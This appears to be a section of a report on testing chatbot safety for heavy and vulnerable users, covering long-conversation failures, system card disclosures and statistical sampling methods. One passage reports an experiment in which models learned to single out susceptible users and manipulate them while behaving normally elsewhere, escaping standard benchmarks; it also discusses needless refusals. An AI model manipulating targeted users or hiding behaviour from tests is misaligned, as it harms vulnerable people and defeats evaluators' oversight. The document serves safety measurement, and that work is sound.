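Sonnet 4.5 failed about half as often as Opus 4.1 on every test, so the single requests alone showed which model was safer and by roughly what proportion. But they were a badly misleading guide to how Opus 4.1 would handle a conversation that had already gone wrong. It failed on 2.8% of the single requests and 64% of the continued conversations, a 23-fold difference. The tests differ in subject matter and difficulty as well as length, so length may explain only part of the difference.

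### The same advice for different people

A test can contain the right messages and still miss the people at risk, because a response that is safe for most users may be dangerous for a few. Advice to eat 500 fewer calories a day is reasonable for many people who want to lose weight, but it could seriously harm someone recovering from anorexia.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this changes safety scores. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts and worded so that anyone could have asked them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

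A model judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer twice, first for a generic user and then for a particular client, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. For highly vulnerable clients, they scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and both subjects. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on money. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose.

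Real users might have given the chatbot the missing information themselves, so in a second experiment the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two scores.

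The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers did not formally check the judge against human experts. A judge that has read a list of someone's problems might mark down any advice, even if the problems are irrelevant to it. The results for low-vulnerability clients show that including a profile doesn't in itself lower the score, but an alarming profile might. Testing profiles with serious but irrelevant problems, such as debt when the question is about a sprained ankle, would help to settle this.

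Kempermann and colleagues studied vulnerable users rather than heavy ones, and each of their conversations had a single question. Their result still matters for tests of long use, because after months of conversation a chatbot with memory may know about an illness or a debt that the user no longer mentions. In a test, the chatbot would need that information to adapt its advice, and the judge would need it to decide whether the advice is safe for that person. If only the judge has it, the test holds the chatbot responsible for facts it never received. If neither has it, the test treats everyone as an average user.

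### A model that singled out susceptible users

Memory can also help a model find the people it can exploit. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Most of these users gave good ratings only to appropriate replies, but some also rewarded manipulative or harmful ones. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

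The models identified susceptible users from a description of their character, supplied with the conversation. The researchers used the description partly as a stand-in for what a model could learn about someone from a very long conversation. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity contain no such cue to misbehave, so they largely failed to reveal the problem. One of the researchers expected that adding the cue to every benchmark prompt would make the scores much worse.

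A model that manipulates every user with the cue, and no others, would have a failure rate of 2% in a test where 2% of users have the cue and zero in a test where none do, however many prompts the test contained. The researchers thought that companies could afford to test regularly with every user's stored memory, but that this would probably catch only some of the harmful behaviour.

The experiment shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that any released chatbot is one. The users were simulated, the models were much weaker than those of 2026, and the training rewarded user approval directly. But the incentive exists outside the laboratory too. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to chats that could distort their beliefs or judgment.

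### What companies disclose about their tests

System cards are the main public record of which of the three targets a company's tests represent. The table describes OpenAI's tests for self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance in the GPT-5.1 addendum and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Test | Source of the user's words | Turns | Sessions and memory | What OpenAI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
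| GPT-5.1: mental health, reliance and self-harm | Based on difficult production conversations | "Very long", no number | Not stated | Whether the output breaks OpenAI's policy |
| Astra: production benchmarks | Based on difficult production conversations | Not stated | Not stated | Whether the response and any actions are safe |
| Astra: implied self-harm or violence | Not stated | Several messages, no number | With and without warning signs from other conversations | Whether the model notices the danger and responds safely |
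| Astra: users under 18 | Difficult examples derived from production | Not stated | Not stated | Whether the model follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers |

All four represent hard cases, and OpenAI cautions against treating the error rates as typical of production. It describes the conversations in the production benchmarks as "representative of challenging examples from production data", which doesn't make clear whether the wording is users' own or rewritten. It ran these benchmarks on the model alone, without the product's other safeguards.

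The tests for implied danger most closely resemble heavy use. No single message reveals the user's intent, so the model must infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also ran these tests with safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. The Astra card also includes "dynamic" mental-health benchmarks, in which simulated users behave adversarially.

Anthropic divides its tests differently. Its cards for Claude Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, published between June and September 2026, summarise how the models handle user wellbeing. The two later cards separate single requests from multi-turn conversations. These summaries indicate whether a new model does better or worse than the last, but not how often either fails. Both companies have since published newer cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026)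 reviewed Anthropic's latest that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The third premise therefore holds better for some conditions of heavy use than for others. By November 2025, OpenAI had described its hard test conversations as typically very long, so the common complaint that companies test only short exchanges is wrong about OpenAI. But OpenAI fills the earlier turns of those conversations with bad replies from past models, which tests whether a new model can recover from those replies but not whether it would have led the user to the same point itself. Without a number of turns, nobody outside the company can tell whether "very long" means 40 messages or 4,000.

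The premise is stronger for sessions and memory. Only one of the four tests in the table uses information from other conversations, and that information consists of warning signs. ChatGPT also stores ordinary notes to personalise its responses, and such notes increased sycophancy in several of the memory experiments. As OpenAI describes them, none of the four tests follows one person from day to day.

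Companies could answer most of these questions without publishing any prompts. For each test, they could report the median and maximum number of turns, the share of items that include stored memory, and the share in which the user returns after a break. With the same figures for live traffic, outsiders could estimate *h* and *t* and calculate how far the test differs from real use.

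## Sampling and weighting tests for rare, severe harm

Severe failures are so rare that a safety test of ordinary size will often find none. The conclusions a developer can draw from that result depend on how many independent trials the test contained and which users' conversations they came from.

### What a clean result proves

If a model fails at a true rate *p*, its chance of passing all *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* requests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. That bound is about 1% for 300 requests and 0.1% for 3,000.

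Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug studies, advises reviewers who see a claim that no serious effects occurred to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

Kaur applied the rule to public safety benchmarks in July 2026. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the whole set 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass it 95% of the time.

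Kaur also calculated how much a clean result should raise the odds that a model fails at half a given rate rather than at the full rate. If the full rate is 1%, passing all 520 prompts multiplies those odds by about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and if it is 1 in 10,000, they hardly change. When the full rate is below about 1 in 750, a single failure among the 520 prompts shifts the odds more than a clean result does.

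If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't even double the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers need other kinds of evidence rather than a larger benchmark.

Some known harms are close to that limit. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide 3.7 times per 100,000 replies. To show that a model does so less often, a developer would need to check about 81,000 independent replies to ordinary traffic and find no such help in any of them.

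A developer can get more evidence from each trial by making failures more likely, but only if the method separates safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails.

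The rule of three also applies only to the mix of users in the test. If 30 of 3,000 trials without a failure come from heavy users, the overall failure rate for that mix is probably below 1 in 1,000, but the rate for heavy users could still be almost 1 in 10. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives a similar warning about averages across all the patients in a drug study.

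### Many replies to one person

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but replies to the same person are usually related. A chatbot that endorses someone's delusion at message 50 will probably do so again at message 52.

Suppose a test scores *m* replies to each person. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0, replies to one person are no more alike than replies to strangers, and if it is 1, they all receive the same score. The design effect is

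1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent replies that would be equally informative. For example, 1,000 replies to 50 people, with 20 replies each and a ρ of 0.3, have a design effect of 6.7 and are as informative as about 149 independent replies. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 2%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent replies would give. Kaur points out that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering directly.

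Adding replies to the same people soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of people divided by ρ, the correlation between replies to the same person. DelusionEval uses the logs of 18 people. If ρ were 0.3, its replies would be worth at most 60 independent ones, even if each person supplied 20,000 messages.

Moore and colleagues allowed for this clustering by resampling people, and then conversations, when they calculated margins of error. Each person had supplied between 3 and 99 excerpts, so they also repeated their main comparisons between older and newer models, and between smaller and larger ones, leaving out one person at a time. Every difference kept the same direction, so no single person was responsible for those results, though the 18 people may still be unlike other users.

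The value of ρ depends on what researchers are measuring. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 related rows of data were as informative as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median, but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer therefore has to estimate ρ specifically for severe failures and can't reuse the value from an average quality score.

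Scoring the same reply repeatedly adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Scoring more people's conversations would provide far more information than running the judge again.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by treating the whole conversation as one trial. Kaur does this for attacks in which an expert adapts each message to the last reply, so an attack of a hundred messages counts as one trial. Weilnhammer and colleagues also argue for judging mental-health safety over whole conversations. By this standard, a simulated month of 3,000 exchanges with one person would also count as one trial.

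Published results often leave unclear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the report did not give how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

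### Weighting results back to real use

A developer who needs more heavy users than a random sample would contain can divide the population into strata and sample each one separately. Let *W* be a stratum's share of the population and *r* its failure rate in the test. The overall failure rate is then

Σ*W*·*r*,

the sum over all strata of share times failure rate. However many heavy users the developer tests, their results count in this total only in proportion to their true share.

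Without the weights, a mixed sample doesn't describe any real population. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations, contains 1,227 messages chosen without regard to whether they require memory and 373 chosen because they do. It reports the two sets separately and uses only the first to describe ordinary traffic.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Software gives each item a risk score, and items with high scores and many views have a greater chance of selection. A language model then decides whether each selected item breaks the rules, and the estimate weights the item by one over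 its chance of selection. Items with low scores keep some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for items the sample could never include.

Williams and colleagues show why such methods are needed with the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing such a failure.

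The developer also has to decide how many trials to spend on each stratum. The variance of the overall estimate, a measure of its random error, is the sum over strata of *W*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *n* is now the number of trials in that stratum. For a fixed total number of trials, this sum is smallest when

*n* is proportional to *W*√(*r*(1 − *r*)).

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, assigns more trials to large strata and to those with less predictable results. For a stratum with failure rate *r*, the number of trials relative to its size is proportional to √(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is close to √*r* when failures are rare. A group with 100 times the failure rate of another therefore receives only about ten times as many trials for its size.

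### Severity, worst groups and worst tails

A tactless reply and instructions for suicide count equally in the overall failure rate if both break the scoring rule. To estimate how much harm a model does, a developer can assign failures in each stratum an average severity *v* and calculate Σ*W*·*r*·*v*. Similarly, Kempermann and colleagues had their judge consider both how likely each answer was to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

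Severity weights can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model produces 1 severe and 100 mild failures per million replies, and another produces 2 severe and 20 mild ones. If a severe failure counts as much as 50 mild ones, the second model does less harm. If it counts as much as 100, the first does. A developer should publish both the weights and the separate counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

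A worst-group score is the highest failure rate in any stratum, so it shows which group fares worst even if that group is small. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports results in enough detail to identify such groups. Its researchers ran ten trials for each combination of invented user, platform and stage of crisis, and counted the trials with at least five harmful features. On Replika and three Character.AI personas, 30% to 100% of trials reached that level when the user was thinking about suicide, and 70% to 100% did when the user was planning it.

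Ten trials per combination are enough to reveal a problem this large but not to rank the groups. Three failures in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Testing more groups also makes the highest observed failure rate more likely to be inflated by chance. If 20 groups all had a true failure rate of 10%, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of them failed three or more times in ten trials.

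A tail average, the mean loss over a model's worst results, measures how bad those results are without defining groups in advance. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and averaged the worst 5% of each model's results. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same overall average loss, 0.46 and 0.45, but Claude's tail average was slightly worse, at 3.78 compared with 3.50. They were the only two models to switch ranks, so the tail average added little to the ranking in this test.

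Averaging the worst 5% of replies adds nothing to the overall failure rate when scores are simply pass or fail and fewer than 5% of replies fail. The worst 5% then contains every failure plus some passes, so its average is 20 times the overall failure rate. The measure becomes useful when scores have several levels of severity, or when a developer first adds up the harm to each person and then averages the worst-affected people. What share of the worst results to average is also a matter of judgment, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same measure to train models, leaves open how to choose it.

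### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each have one conversation a week. Heavy users make up 1%, and 1 in 1,000 of their conversations contains a severe failure. For everyone else, the rate is 1 in 100,000. Together, the 10,000 heavy users experience about ten failures a week, and so do the other 990,000 users as a group. The overall rate is about 2 per 100,000 conversations.

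The developer can test 10,000 conversations, each from a different person. The table compares three ways of choosing the conversations. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, given here in failures per 100,000 conversations.

| | Proportional sample | Neyman allocation | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users tested | 100 | 917 | 5,000 |
| Other users tested | 9,900 | 9,083 | 5,000 |
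| Chance of seeing any failure | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| Standard error, overall rate | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Standard error, heavy users' rate | 316 | 104 | 45 |

The proportional sample would probably find no severe failures in 10,000 conversations, and a company could truthfully report that result. The even split would almost certainly find some, nearly all among heavy users. It would also give better information about heavy users while estimating the overall rate about as precisely as the proportional sample does.

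None of the three designs measures the overall rate well, because even the smallest standard error is larger than the true rate of 2. A developer using Neyman allocation would need about 480,000 conversations to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the true rate. With 10,000 conversations, the realistic aims are to find failures and to measure the rate among heavy users.

The weights matter most with the even split. If that sample contains five failures among heavy users and none among the rest, the unweighted rate is 50 per 100,000, which is 25 times the true rate. The weighted rate is 1 per 100,000, half the true rate, because the sample happened to contain no failures among ordinary users.

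Neyman allocation minimises the error in the estimated overall failure rate, so it gives heavy users only 9% of the trials. A developer may instead want to estimate total harm. If a failure does ten times as much harm to a heavy user as to anyone else, perhaps because it reinforces months of earlier conversation, multiplying each stratum's term by its severity raises heavy users' share to 50%. Measuring the difference between the two groups' failure rates as precisely as possible would require giving heavy users 91% of the trials.

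### Steps a developer could take

A developer with access to usage logs could run a test of this kind as follows:

1. **Choose the strata.** Before seeing any results, the developer could define three levels of use by the number of messages sent in the past month, and split each by whether recent conversations show signs of crisis. This would separate heavy users from vulnerable ones. Every user should belong to exactly one stratum.
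2. **Estimate their shares from logs.** Message counts are enough to identify heavy users, but finding people in crisis requires a classifier. The shares should refer to people if the final rate is per person, and to conversations if it is per conversation.
3. **Sample people first.** Taking one conversation from each person prevents a few prolific users from dominating the sample and makes the trials close to independent.
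4. **Start replays late.** For long conversations, the developer could restore the history up to messages 20, 100 and 400 and have the new model write the next reply at each point. A simulated user could continue some of the conversations for several more exchanges.
5. **Check the scores.** Clinicians should review every severe failure that the model judge reports. The developer should also give the judge known failures, to see how many it misses.
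6. **Report each stratum separately.** For each one, the developer should publish its share of users, the numbers of people and conversations tested, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate.

The second step can require a lot of screening. *ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that finding 500 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population may mean checking about 25,000 records. An estimated 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so OpenAI would have to check more than 700,000 users to find 500 who do, and its classifier would also wrongly flag many others.

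Starting a test late in an existing conversation saves most of the computing cost. At 250 tokens per message, a reply after 400 messages requires about 100,000 input tokens. Regenerating the whole conversation requires about 10 million input tokens for the chatbot's replies alone. At $1 per million tokens, 5,000 late replies would cost about $500, compared with $50,000 for the same number of complete conversations. The developer would still need some complete conversations to see how the new model behaves from the start.

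Mistakes by the judge matter more as failures become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flagged items are false alarms. In the worked example, the same error rate would make about half of flagged conversations false alarms among heavy users and about 99% among ordinary users. In the even split, clinicians would have to review only about 15 flagged conversations, five real failures and ten false alarms.

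Missed failures are harder to find. If clinicians read 300 conversations that the judge passed and find nothing wrong, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1% contain a missed failure. That limit is ten times the heavy users' failure rate in the worked example, so the judge also needs a test on known failures.

Companies already have most of the numbers needed for the last step but rarely publish them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to calculate a design effect.

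### Privacy, unknown rates and cost

A company could label each conversation with its stratum, take one per person and then delete the account identifier. This responds to the objection that choosing heavy users requires linking conversations to accounts, since the test itself doesn't require anyone's identity.

This protects people less in long conversations. Someone who has written 400 messages about their family and job may be identifiable without a name. Moore and colleagues had this problem with their longest histories. A company could keep the replays on its own systems and let people see only the flagged excerpts, but those would often be the most private parts. Asking users for permission would help, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

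Another objection is that Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the test is supposed to measure, and a small pilot can estimate those rates badly. If a developer first tests 100 heavy users whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. With an estimated rate of zero, the formula would assign these users no further trials.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The method starts with a few trials in every stratum, then repeatedly draws a plausible value for each stratum's variance and puts the next trial where it would reduce the error most. A stratum with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps adding trials there. On a collection of online comments, its error was within about 8% of the best possible and 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers of trials in each stratum. Simpler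 methods that relied on a small pilot sometimes had more than ten times the error.

A rough guess at the failure rates may be enough to decide how to allocate tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used the variation in a substitute model's answers to predict where results would be least certain. This reduced the average squared error to about 84% of the error from simple random sampling, compared with about 91% for equal or proportional allocation. A chatbot developer could use the previous model's failure rates in the same way.

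Errors in the assumed user shares bias the estimate, while poor guesses about failure rates only make it less precise. If the developer in the worked example believed that heavy users made up 2% of users when they actually made up 1%, the estimated overall failure rate would be about 50% too high on average.

Cost can also reduce the number of heavy users in a test. When trials in some strata cost more, Morikawa and colleagues divide each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per trial. If a long conversation costs 25 times as much to test as a short one, heavy users' share of the trials in the worked example falls from 9% to 2%. This allocation is the most efficient for estimating the overall failure rate, but it includes too few heavy users to learn much about their failure rate. A developer who cares about both rates should first set a minimum number of heavy users, then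 allocate the remaining trials.

Sampling the model's responses more efficiently can further reduce the computing a test needs. A model may respond safely to the same message 9,999 times and dangerously once. Importance sampling makes dangerous responses more common during the test, then reduces their weight in the estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples obtained this way gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most of the harmful requests tested. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues instead concentrate sampling on partly written responses that seem likely to become harmful.

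These two methods reduce the number of responses needed for each conversation, but not the number of people needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to the inputs, by searching for types of question on which a model tends to fail and correcting for having chosen them. This requires knowing how likely each input was to be selected, so a company that simply collects its hardest conversations can't use the correction to calculate a real-world failure rate.

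### Harmless heavy users and monitoring after release

A company that closely tests its chatbot for heavy use may respond to failures by making it respond more cautiously to anyone who uses it a lot. Most of these people are writing code, studying or inventing stories. Suppose 1% of 10,000 heavy users are in danger, and a detector identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 585 people, and 495 of them would not be in danger. OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

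The developer can measure excess caution in the same test. Its heavy-user strata should include novelists and programmers as well as people in crisis, and the scoring rule should count needless refusals and unwanted crisis advice as a separate kind of failure. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in Kaur's review, includes 250 safe prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. A version for heavy users would need long, harmless conversations. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that extra caution for everyone would be unnecessary, since ordinary advice was already safe for people with low vulnerability.

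Some would argue that monitoring after release makes such tests unnecessary. Monitoring covers real users with real memories and needs no simulated messages. A large service would also collect enough conversations in a week to measure rates that no pre-release test could. Pinterest's daily estimates show that a company can do this continuously.

Monitoring also has sampling problems. Hammad and colleagues describe how patients who receive more check-ups can appear to suffer more side effects, because doctors have more chances to notice them. A company that watches heavy users more closely would find more failures among them, unless it recorded each conversation's chance of selection and weighted the results to account for it. User complaints are not a good substitute. At Pinterest, the estimated share of harmful views correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

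The main drawback of monitoring is that it finds failures only after they have reached users. At the rates in the worked example, a service with 700 million weekly users would have about 14,000 severe failures in its first week. Testing 5,000 heavy users' conversations before release would probably have revealed about five, enough to justify delaying the release to investigate. Monitoring would still be necessary to find failures that depend on how people react to the new model, and it would provide the shares and failure rates needed to plan the next test.
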